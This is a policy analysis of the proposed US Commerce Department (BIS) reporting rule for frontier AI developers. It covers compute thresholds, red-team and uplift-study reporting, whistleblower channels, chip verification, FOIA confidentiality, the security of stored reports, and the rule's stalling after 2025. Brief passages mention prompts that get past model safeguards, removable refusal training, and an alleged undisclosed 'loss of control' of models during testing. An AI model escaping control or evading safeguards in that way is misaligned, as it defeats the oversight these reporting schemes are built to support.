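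The number of clusters is even less certain, though it must have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Installed in groups of the minimum size, they would make about 20 clusters at the 16-bit threshold. Companies do not install chips this way, so the figure indicates growth rather than the actual number of clusters.

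Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use. These totals cannot show how many chips a company has networked together, or where. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accounted for only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third, much of it for cloud customers and for services such as recommendations. A cluster rule would therefore have covered much hardware that nobody was using to train frontier models.

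Even so, the upper end of BIS's range may be about right, because BIS counted companies. When Epoch AI compiled its list, it named six American companies known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Adding Anthropic and the cloud companies Amazon and Oracle gives nine. This tally is rough, and a few specialised cloud companies might also belong in it, but it doesn't suggest that the rule would have covered ordinary businesses. Each company would have had more to report than BIS expected when it estimated the cost.

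### Thresholds in other laws

Legislators who wrote reporting laws after 2024 kept computing power as the starting point, and most added another test.

| Law or proposal | Training threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal | More than 10^26 operations | Computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later modifications | Heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
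| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Applies to large developers |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption of systemic risk | The European Commission can designate other models |

Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would cover many more models. Epoch AI's list contained 33 models at or above that level, including Llama 3.1 405B, and two above 10^26. The EU also counts the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, while Biden's order did not.

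The EU's rules come closest to what the Center for Data Innovation wanted. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can assess a model only once it exists, so the EU uses computing power for early notice and performance to correct mistakes.

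California added its revenue test to spare small companies. A California Assembly committee analysis of a frontier AI bill proposed a $100 million revenue threshold, on top of the computing threshold, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train one of the world's largest models and still face only the lighter duties. The BIS proposal would have treated such a start-up like any other company.

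*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the more ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. Unlike the BIS proposal, the California, New York and EU laws do not require companies to report computing clusters. A company that buys 100,000 chips therefore has nothing to report under these laws until it plans or trains a large model.

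## What the reports should contain and how they could be checked

BIS would have learned little more from a notification than that a large training run or cluster existed. It would have learned the details from the company's answers to its questions on the four required topics. The Federal Register proposal named no source of information about a model other than the company that built it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could check companies' answers by inspecting records and premises and taking sworn testimony, under standing regulations reproduced in its *Industrial Base Surveys*. In a typical survey, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. These safeguards discourage lying, but they do less about a company that runs few tests and answers truthfully but describes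 the results favorably. Most of the proposals for fuller reports would have helped with that kind of company.

### Red-team tests

METR found a mistake in the clause on red-teaming. BIS planned to ask about mitigations that "improve performance on these red-team tests", but if a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR's amendment replaced "performance" with "safety". It also restored the order's four kinds of dangerous-capability test to the clause and tied the clause to NIST's draft guidance on misuse, which left companies less room to decide which results were "relevant". The amended clause still covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company might have nothing to report because it had not run any.

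METR also suggested more than a dozen measures that BIS could ask for, including a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge and a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. If every company reported the same tests, an oddly low score would stand out. METR also wanted details of "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The details included the participants' experience, the time they had, and whether the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may provide little uplift in a study but much more once someone removes the refusals.

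Any such list goes out of date, and METR expected newer tests to supplement or replace the ones it suggested. One of these was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI, which had helped create it, announced in February 2026 that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data.

The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to give BIS the raw inputs and outputs of red-team exercises as well as the scores. Companies would also describe the scenarios and the limits of their methods, and include anomalous results, labelled as such. They would send an anonymised profile of each evaluator, covering field, years of experience, earlier red-teaming work, type of employer and any conflicts of interest. A finding of no biological danger means little if none of the testers was a biologist, and the profiles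 would let BIS check this.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose 100 biologists test how much a model helps them plan a biological weapon, compared with other methods, and the company reports an average gain of 10%. At least three quite different sets of results would produce that average.

| Results from 100 testers | Average gain | Median gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gain 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
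| 10 gain 20%, 80 gain 10%, 10 gain nothing | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 gain 200%, 95 gain nothing | 10% | 0% | 200% |

The middle row is based on an example from the Future of Life Institute, with results for the other 80 testers filled in to match the example's average. The last row is an invented extreme and the most alarming of the three, because an attack needs only a few capable people. Yet its median of zero makes it look the safest. If the company discarded the five high results as anomalies, the average would also be zero.

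If a company could not share raw data, the institute proposed that it report the range and distribution of results instead. That would be enough to tell the three rows apart. Raw data could also show why the five testers did so well. They might all have found the same way of questioning the model, which others could copy, or they might have been the only testers with laboratory experience, in which case the evaluators' profiles would matter.

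A few high scores in an uplift study might be due to luck. In many of these studies, one group uses the model and another does not, so nobody can observe how much any one person gained, and in a group of 100 a few people will score well by chance. Officials would need the scores from both groups, and preferably a repeat of the test, before concluding from a few high scores that the model had helped.

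BIS could have rejected an answer that gave only an average under its existing regulations, which treat a survey answer as non-compliant if it "contains only aggregate information in place of specified information". But BIS would first have had to specify that it wanted individual results.

### Employees as a second source

A company's own researchers are likely to be the first to notice a dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute wanted them to have a confidential channel to BIS, in case the company misled officials or its staff disagreed about what a test meant. IAPS proposed a similar channel for employees and outside parties.

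Palisade Research proposed a more detailed version, in which employees could report inaccuracies and safety concerns to the email address that companies used for notifications. Each company would affirm in its own reports that it had told staff about the channel and that its non-disclosure agreements would not punish or discourage anyone from using it. Palisade preferred an anonymous channel with a ban on retaliation, but thought anonymity alone would still be worth having. That was a sensible fallback, because section 705 contains no protection for employees who volunteer information. But if only six people ran a test, their employer could probably guess which of them had complained, even anonymously.

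Palisade's other proposal, quarterly interviews, would have partly solved this. BIS would have picked employees from several teams on a roster and asked them about models' capabilities, their own safety concerns and what they expected next. Because BIS would have chosen them, employees would not have had to come forward, and officials could have compared accounts from different teams with the company's written answers. The interviews would have worked less well if company lawyers had sat in.

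BIS could probably have compelled some of this testimony under its existing regulations, which apply to individuals as well as companies and do not excuse anyone from answering a survey because of a private non-disclosure agreement. It is unclear whether an employee or outside evaluator who volunteered information would have had the same protection. For security reasons, MIRI suggested asking for details of people who had recently left a company, especially those who had had access to sensitive information. BIS could also have used the answers to decide whom to interview.

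California has since enacted part of what these groups wanted. SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. The act protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, a narrower group than Palisade had in mind, so an engineer who works on something else and notices a problem may not be covered. But a covered employee could take a serious concern to BIS even though BIS has no channel of its own.

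### Forecasts and a plain summary

Palisade Research also wanted companies to estimate when they or their competitors would develop models with particular dangerous capabilities, such as automated cyberattacks. BIS could use these forecasts to spot omissions, for instance if a company had predicted a capability for the spring but reported no tests for it in the summer, though a forecast cannot prove that a report is false. Because companies would also estimate their competitors' progress, BIS would have several estimates for the same company.

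MIRI asked for forecasts that companies already had, which is probably better than asking them to write new ones for BIS. A company might skew a forecast written for BIS to avoid attention, but it has reason to make its internal forecasts accurate because it relies on them for planning. The request also fits BIS's usual practice, since the agency already tells companies that it regards forecasts in its surveys as speculative.

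Palisade's short summary form for non-experts would have made it harder for a company to hide an important result in technical detail. It would also have helped address the trade associations' complaint that officials would have too much to read, but it would have done little to expose a false report.

### Checking computing power

Facts about hardware are easier to verify than facts about a model, because chip sellers and electricity suppliers can corroborate them. The proposal's four topics did not mention computing clusters, so MIRI proposed a fifth covering their location, capabilities, use and security. MIRI's questions would have covered chip inventories, electricity use and supply contracts, large customers, and hardware sold in the previous six months.

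Officials could have checked some of these answers against others. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A company that reported 50,000 chips but used 140 megawatts would have had to explain the difference.

MIRI also wanted companies to report how much of each cluster's time went on training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold performs about 3 × 10^26 useful operations in a quarter. If a company used half of those for training, it could have done one run above the 10^26 threshold. The company might truthfully say it had done only smaller runs, but BIS would have had reason to ask for a list of them.

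The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to collect the same facts from different parties. BIS would keep a registry of large clusters and the individual chips in them. Developers would report the hardware they had trained on, data centres would report the chips they held, and chip makers would report large sales and who the buyers were. Sellers and cloud providers would also find out how customers planned to use the equipment. If a chip maker reported selling 60,000 chips to a company that claimed to own 20,000, BIS would know that some were unaccounted for, perhaps because the company had resold them. The institute also wanted large resales to be reported.

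As a next step, the institute proposed checks built into the chips. It wanted sellers, within a year, to verify chips' locations by timing messages. A server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. This would help to confirm that a chip was in the right part of the country, but would not show which building it was in or whether it belonged to a large cluster.

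The Future of Life Institute described later measures that would have gone beyond checking reports: chips that record their own history and run only approved software, and licences that would expire if the owner used a chip for something unapproved. Whoever controlled such licences could decide who may use the chips, which is a much larger power than BIS had proposed. Even the best registry could not have shown whether a red-team report was honest.

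MIRI also wanted cluster operators to report whether they could shut their hardware down in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. It wanted developers to explain who could order a halt to dangerous development or deployment, on what criteria, and what they had learned from drills. A company can easily claim to have an emergency plan, but having to describe its last drill would let BIS see whether anyone had tried the plan.

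### The case for asking less

Raw data takes a long time to read. If each of the 100 biologists in the example exchanged 200 messages with the model, there would be 20,000 messages. At a minute each, an official would need 333 hours to read them, the same amount of time BIS estimated one company would need for a whole year's reports.

SIIA feared that BIS would collect more than it could use, and wanted requests limited to records "narrowly tailored" to national defence. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* likewise called for "only essential data points". Neither group specified which data points were essential, so BIS could not have built a questionnaire from their advice.

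BIS could have answered much of this objection without losing access to the raw data. Section 705 allows the government to require companies to keep records as well as send reports. BIS could have asked for the distribution of results in every report, required companies to keep the underlying records for a few years, and called for them only when something looked wrong. Companies would still have had to store the data, but officials would not have had to read all of it.

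Both associations also wanted to be consulted before the questions changed. CCIA proposed an open consultation to draft the standard questionnaire, with time for further talks before each revision. CCIA had reason to want this in the rule because BIS intended to use a general approval it already held for industry surveys, and agencies can usually add a questionnaire under such an approval without another round of public comment.

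Supporters of the proposal, as well as opponents, wanted clearer questions. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the proposal lacked the detail companies needed to comply. The Center for AI Policy praised the rule's design but also asked BIS to spell out the required information. IAPS wanted several kinds of stakeholders, not only companies, to help develop reporting standards.

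Encode Justice supported BIS's freedom to change its questions because it would keep the rule from becoming obsolete. The group cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a model before release, and that the team had judged the model unsafe after further review. Employees disagreed about the reason. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions outside the normal schedule around large training runs and in the two weeks before a release. A long consultation before every new question would have made such timely questions impossible. BIS could have consulted on a stable core questionnaire and kept the right to ask a few urgent questions without notice.

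### What SIIA's remarks suggest about the January 2024 survey

BIS has not published the January 2024 survey, but Wilson Sonsini expected the first questions under the new rule to resemble it. SIIA's comment is therefore indirect evidence of what BIS meant to ask, and what follows is inferred from the changes SIIA requested.

SIIA came closest to describing the survey. It mentioned "the set of benchmarks collected to assess general performance", which strongly suggests that BIS had asked for benchmark scores. SIIA also asked for "more open-ended, explanatory responses", so some questions probably offered fixed choices or little room to explain.

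SIIA also wanted companies to be able to say that they apply many mitigations partly in the model and partly in the application built on it. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse questions about weapons and also add a filter to its chatbot that blocks such questions before they reach the model. BIS had probably asked about safeguards as though they were all in the model. SIIA's correction is fair, because a report on the model alone could make a product look less safe than it is. But the filter would not block questions from a thief who had copied the model's weights, so BIS would have needed to know about the two kinds of safeguard separately.

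SIIA also thought it would often be better to ask whether a company had put the right mitigations in place than to focus on a "pause" in development or deployment. Several developers had adopted safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and SIIA said these were evolving. The survey had presumably asked when a company would stop. An answer about mitigations would describe what the company is doing now, but not whether any result would make it stop or who would decide, which is what MIRI wanted BIS to ask.

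SIIA called outside evaluators valuable for assessing risk but said they were "not typically in a position" to decide whether a model was suitable for deployment. BIS may have asked whether an outside body had approved a model, or could block it. METR's account of its own work supports SIIA's view, since it described its pre-release tests of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "exploratory". Evaluators with limited time and access can seldom certify that a model has no problems, even though they can find some.

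### Published reports and outside evaluators since 2025

Companies now publish much of what BIS wanted to know about red-teaming. The system cards that developers release with their major models describe safety tests and their results. Anthropic also issues risk reports under a safety policy it rewrote in February 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

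Even a frank published report can leave the important judgement to the company. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. An official who wanted to test that conclusion would need the kind of data the Future of Life Institute asked for.

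Companies' own test results may not apply to the products they release. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the version released the following April and got about 10%. Both figures could be correct, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, and the computing power and the set of problems may also have differed. A company could have sent BIS the higher figure in good faith, and only a description of the test conditions would have shown that it did not apply to the released model.

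California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests a more serious gap. If the state's untested figures are right, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its losses of control during testing.

Outside evaluators may soon see more than they did in 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could notice tests that are missing from its reports, which METR could hardly do from outside. How much this helps the government depends on whether the evaluators may take their concerns to officials without the company's consent, as IAPS wanted for third parties.

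The federal government has also drawn up a voluntary framework for companies to disclose information about frontier models and submit them for review before release. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which asked BIS for the full text on 7 August 2026, reports that an administration official had said the framework was complete by 1 August. By 1 September, Protect Democracy was in court over that request and three others, according to its filing (Protect Democracy, 2026).

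## Trade secrets and the security of stored reports

Commenters who worried about confidentiality often grouped together two separate dangers. Officials might release a report to someone who requested it or to another part of government, or an intruder might steal it. US law already protected the reports fairly well against release, though not quite in the way BIS and the trade associations assumed. BIS had proposed almost no measures to prevent theft, and other agencies' experience suggests it needed them.

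### The ban on disclosure

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing or disclosing information collected under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or the company supplying it asks for confidentiality. The President can lift the ban by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

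BIS put this into practice in section 702.3 of its regulations, which it explained in *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). BIS deems every survey answer confidential, so a company does not have to request confidentiality. The regulation also gives the President's power to make exceptions to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, so the official in charge of collecting the reports could also have decided to disclose them. He might have done so if, for example, a report described a flaw in a model that weapons manufacturers were already using and BIS needed to warn them. The regulation does not require him to tell the company first or to give reasons.

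The proposal left a gap in this protection. Section 702.3 covers information submitted "in response to a survey", but companies would have sent their quarterly notifications without receiving one. BIS promised in its Federal Register commentary to treat everything submitted under the rule as confidential, but it did not propose to amend section 702.3. A company could have closed the gap by including a request for confidentiality in each notification, because the statute protects any information collected under section 705 that comes with such a request.

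The ban also restricts only what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may disclose, not how it may use what it learns. Hinckley Allen expected the reports to guide future export controls, which BIS also writes. In its instructions for another survey, BIS assured companies that their individual answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding. It gave AI developers no similar assurance about export licences or anything else.

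### Whether the public could have obtained the reports

An agency must release records requested under FOIA unless an exemption applies. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

On a web page about an earlier survey of the space industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated flatly that survey responses are exempt from FOIA. That claim seems to rest on section 705(d), through exemption 3, but a 1978 case casts doubt on whether the section qualifies. A statute qualifies for exemption 3 only if it leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of information. In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps*, the federal appeals court in Washington considered a clause in an export control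 law that was almost identical to section 705(d). The Commerce Department had used the clause to withhold reports that exporters had filed about foreign boycotts. It protected information that officials deemed confidential or that companies asked them to keep confidential, unless the head of the agency found withholding "contrary to the national interest". The court held that the clause did not qualify because it gave officials too much discretion.

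Exemption 3 was a less certain protection than BIS's web page implied. BIS could still have argued that "national defense" is a narrower test than "national interest", and it is unclear whether any court has ruled on section 705(d) itself.

FOIA's Exemption 4 would probably have protected most of the reports anyway. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Companies keep their training plans and security measures private, and BIS had assured them that it would keep the reports private. Agencies must normally warn a company before releasing its commercial information, and the company can sue to stop them. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets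 without legal authority.

A requester might still have obtained some information. A company could hardly claim that test results it had already published were confidential. A requester could also have argued that the result of a biological weapons test concerns public safety rather than commerce, though courts have usually read "commercial" broadly. Since 2016, an agency relying on exemption 4 has also had to show that it can foresee harm from disclosure, unless another law forbids the release.

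The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for the reports to be exempt from FOIA requests, and CCIA wanted the rule to state this explicitly. SIIA asked only whether BIS would exempt them. An explicit exemption would have added little. FOIA's exemption 3 requires a statute, so BIS could not have created that protection by regulation. The statement might have helped a little under exemption 4, but it would have repeated an assurance that BIS had already given.

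Congress could have granted what the associations wanted. The year after the *Kreps* decision, it gave export licence applications explicit protection from public disclosure. Since 2009, any new statute that exempts records from disclosure has had to cite exemption 3. BIS could have made a smaller but more useful change on its own by extending section 702.3 to the notifications.

### Sharing with other agencies and Congress

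Some supporters of the rule worried that BIS would not share the reports widely enough. MIRI wanted the results of dangerous-capability tests to go to the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which had the expertise to interpret them. IAPS asked BIS to set criteria for deciding which organisations should receive which information. It suggested tagging groups of reports on a particular issue so that BIS could share them with the relevant bodies for a set period. It also thought BIS might eventually become a clearing house for safety information.

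Section 705(d) does not say whether passing a report to another federal agency counts as disclosing it. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph to the section that prohibited disclosing records of the Office of Price Stabilization, which had controlled prices during the Korean War, "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress removed the paragraph in 1992. Because Congress explicitly banned sharing between agencies in that paragraph, the section's ordinary ban probably covers only disclosure outside the government. But the paragraph can also support the opposite reading, because Congress evidently thought that a broad ban on disclosure needed exceptions for official recipients.

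Congress has been clearer in a newer part of the same chapter, which covers investments that raise national security concerns. According to PolicyRisk, that provision lets officials share confidential filings with Congress and, if the Secretary approves, with American or allied government agencies for national security purposes. Similar wording in section 705 would have settled the question for AI reports.

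BIS could hardly have refused a congressional committee's request for the reports. FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, and courts have generally allowed agencies to give committees trade secrets that they could not give the public. A committee can promise to keep a report private, but the Constitution protects members of Congress who read one aloud in debate.

IAPS's ideas would have been harder to carry out when the recipients were outside government. Giving an independent laboratory a company's test results would count as disclosure on any reading, so the Under Secretary would first have had to determine that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. MIRI's plan for BIS to share some general, low-risk information more widely had a similar difficulty, because section 702.3 treats every survey answer as confidential. BIS would have needed to change that section or get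 the company's consent.

BIS normally protects companies' confidential data by publishing survey results only as totals, but totals offer little protection when very few companies report. Suppose only two companies had trained models above the threshold, and BIS announced that their training runs used a total of 3 × 10^26 operations. A company that had used 1.2 × 10^26 would know that its rival had used 1.8 × 10^26.

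### What a thief could have taken

The reports would have contained not the model weights themselves but much of what someone would want to know before trying to steal them, including who held the weights and what measures protected them. If BIS had also asked where the computing clusters were, as Biden's order required, the same archive would have held their locations.

Several commenters asked for more detailed reports, which would have made the stored information more valuable to a thief. METR suggested that BIS ask companies which measures they had and had not adopted from each of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A list of missing defences would help officials judge whether a company was careless, but it would help an attacker even more. MIRI wanted companies to describe recent security incidents and near misses, how long they kept activity logs, and which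 staff could reach the hardware. Chaudhry requested raw test data, which could include prompts that had got past a model's safeguards and the dangerous answers the model gave.

A single archive covering as many as 15 companies, which they would update every quarter, would show an intruder which company was the easiest target. The intruder could in principle collect the same information from the companies one by one, and would still have to break into a company to get its model weights. MIRI, which wanted BIS to collect far more than the agency had proposed, acknowledged that a leak would be "a large security liability to the data centers".

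### The objection to email

Under the proposed section, companies would have sent their notifications to an ordinary email address, then submitted detailed answers in a form that BIS would specify later. The objection to email clearly applied to the notifications, which contained plans for training runs and clusters that competitors and investors would have liked to see. It might not have applied to the answers, which would have contained the details of weight security. BIS normally uses an electronic system for its surveys, and the proposal would have allowed it to do the same for AI companies.

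SIIA criticised the practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email. The proposal does not mention this practice, but SIIA seems to have known what was in the January 2024 survey, so companies may well have returned their answers to it this way. The practice protects a file from someone who intercepts one message, but not from someone who can read the whole mailbox, which contains both the file and the password.

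Critics and supporters of the rule proposed remedies that would have worked well together.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Against an intruder reading BIS's email | Against an intruder in BIS's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encrypted email | METR | Hides the contents, but not who wrote or when | No help if staff save decrypted copies |
| Web portal like one run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | SIIA | Keeps reports out of the mailbox | Depends on the portal's own defences |
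| Encrypted file-sharing platform | Center for AI Policy | Keeps reports out of the mailbox | Helps if the intruder cannot get the keys |
| Isolated storage with limits on copying data out | SIIA | No help if reports arrive by email | Harder to enter, and harder to take much |
| Tiers of confidentiality | MIRI | No help | Can limit the theft to one tier |
| Collecting less data | SIIA and CCIA | Less to read | Less to take |

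METR explained how BIS could have kept email and made it much safer. BIS would publish a key that anyone could use to encrypt a message, and only BIS would hold the matching key needed to decrypt it. The message would stay encrypted on every server along the way, including the government's own. METR also recommended strict access controls and automated defences against phishing, since an attacker who tricks an official can often get around the encryption.

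The CISA site that SIIA had in mind collects forms in which software suppliers attest that they follow secure development practices. These forms are far less sensitive than a description of how a company guards its model weights. BIS could therefore have copied the submission process, but it would have needed stronger protection for the reports it stored. The Center for AI Policy did not name a platform in the summary of its comment.

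MIRI's proposed tiers would have helped BIS decide where to spend its effort. The top tier would hold algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished insights that make training much more efficient or teach a model dangerous skills, along with the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details. MIRI compared algorithmic secrets to weapons designs. The middle tier would hold test results, which selected agencies and trusted partners could see. BIS's regulations don't have such tiers, and their use of "confidential" is unrelated to the classification of national security secrets. BIS could have kept the top tier on a classified network, but fewer officials could then have read it.

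CCIA wanted the rule to describe BIS's security protocols. The rule could have named the security standard that the system had to meet, which would have let companies judge whether the protection was adequate without showing attackers how the network was built. The guidelines METR requested on sharing reports inside and outside BIS would have served a similar purpose, and companies had as much reason as safety groups to want them.

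SIIA and CCIA treated the danger as a reason for BIS to collect less information, while MIRI insisted that the sensitivity of the data should not become an excuse for "insufficient reporting or oversight". Each position makes sense for different parts of the archive. BIS needed to know whether a company's weights were secure, but it could have learned much of that by inspecting the company's records on its premises, which section 705 allows, and keeping only its conclusions. Test results are harder to assess this way, because officials may need to compare them across companies and over time. MIRI also reminded BIS that it would need its own security experts to interpret the answers.

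### What other breaches suggest

Hackers linked to China broke into Commerce Department email 16 months before the proposal. In May and June 2023, they read messages belonging to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials at about two dozen organisations. They got in without passwords by using a Microsoft signing key they had obtained to forge the digital tokens that give access to mailboxes. A federal review board later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

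That attack supports SIIA's objection, because an intruder with the same access to the AI reporting mailbox would have found the encrypted files and their passwords together. Better passwords or more careful staff at BIS would not have helped, but METR's method would have, because Microsoft would not have held the key needed to read the messages.

Hinckley Allen asked how the government would protect the reports in light of Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that American officials attribute to the Chinese state. Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone and internet companies, and press reports in October 2024 revealed that it had reached systems the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Volt Typhoon hid in the networks of utilities and other critical infrastructure. Both campaigns show that a capable government was looking for this kind of target, but they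 are weaker evidence about how safely BIS would store the reports, since the networks belonged mostly to private companies. The wiretap systems are still a useful warning, because companies maintained them to meet a legal duty to the government and spies targeted them.

A closer precedent is the January 2024 breach of the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, run by CISA, the agency whose portal SIIA recommended as a model. Chemical plants had used the tool to submit vulnerability assessments and site security plans. Like the AI reports, these were compulsory descriptions of dangerous assets and their defences. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, and said the files were encrypted. A web portal can therefore be breached, but encrypting its files can limit the damage.

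In December 2024, after the comment period, the Treasury Department disclosed that hackers it linked to China had entered its systems through a contractor's remote-support software. Press reports said the hackers had reached the office that reviews foreign investments, which collects confidential company filings under a different section of the DPA.

The evidence about BIS's own systems is older or less direct. In 2006, attackers working through Chinese servers forced the bureau to replace hundreds of computers and cut its staff off from normal internet access for more than a month. Officials said at the time that they had no evidence of lost data. In 2022, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that a team simulating an attack on the Census Bureau, which is also part of the department, had gained control of important systems without being noticed at first. Those systems were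 vulnerable even though the Census Bureau operates under a strict confidentiality law.

BIS and its predecessors have surveyed the defence industry since the mid-1980s, and there seems to be no publicly known case of someone stealing the answers. But few of those surveys would have interested a foreign intelligence service as much as the proposed AI survey.

### Protection under other laws

California's legislature gave AI companies the express exemption from public disclosure that the trade associations had wanted from BIS. Under SB 53, the state's Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or reports from covered employees. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets,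 public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to the summaries of internal-use risks to staff who need to know, and protect the summaries from unauthorised access.

Under SB 53, large developers must also publish their safety frameworks, but they may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The most sensitive text stays with the company, but an investigator can still ask for it.

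The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 likewise let developers redact the safety protocols they publish, but allowed the attorney general to see a fuller text. Later amendments may affect these terms. The state's general freedom of information law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release would endanger computer security.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to SIIA's request for data minimisation. It requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, put adequate cybersecurity measures in place, and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it.

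BIS did not propose a date for deleting companies' answers. After three years of quarterly reports from 15 companies, it could have held 180 sets of answers. Keeping only the latest set from each company would have left 15 and prevented an intruder from stealing the history of every company's plans and tests. But BIS would have lost that history too, and it needed earlier answers to notice when a company had changed its account. A sensible compromise would have been to keep the test results and delete old descriptions of security measures, which officials seldom need once a company has replaced those measures.

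## Why no final rule followed

BIS never had to decide how to store the reports, because it never finished the rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024. Donald Trump took office 101 days later and on his first day revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. His administration does not seem to have explained publicly what, if anything, it decided about the proposal, so the reasons have to be inferred from dates, lists of pending rules and how BIS handled its other work.

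### From the comment deadline to the revocation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | The comment period closes |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election |
| December 2024 | The Commerce Department lists the rule as one it plans to finalise |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes its AI diffusion rule on exports of chips and models |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 and freezes new regulations |
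| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which orders a review of actions taken under the old order |
| 4 September 2025 | The new administration publishes its first list of pending rules, with the reporting rule still on it |
| 3 July 2026 | The administration posts its next list |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI |

The freeze of 20 January left the proposal in place, but BIS could no longer finalise it without approval from a Trump appointee. In the memorandum, Trump told agencies to issue no rule without such approval, to pull back rules waiting for publication, and to consider delaying published rules that had not taken effect. The last two instructions did not apply to the reporting rule because it was only a proposal.

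Executive Order 14179 applied more directly to the proposal. Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that conflicted with his new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. BIS had issued the proposal under Biden's order, so it was subject to the review. The reviewers do not seem to have published a list of what they found, and nobody outside the government can tell whether they discussed the proposal.

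### The proposal's formal status

The Unified Agenda lists the regulations that federal agencies are working on. In the December 2024 edition, the Commerce Department put the reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The label means that the agency's next planned step was a final rule, but it doesn't show that anyone had drafted one.

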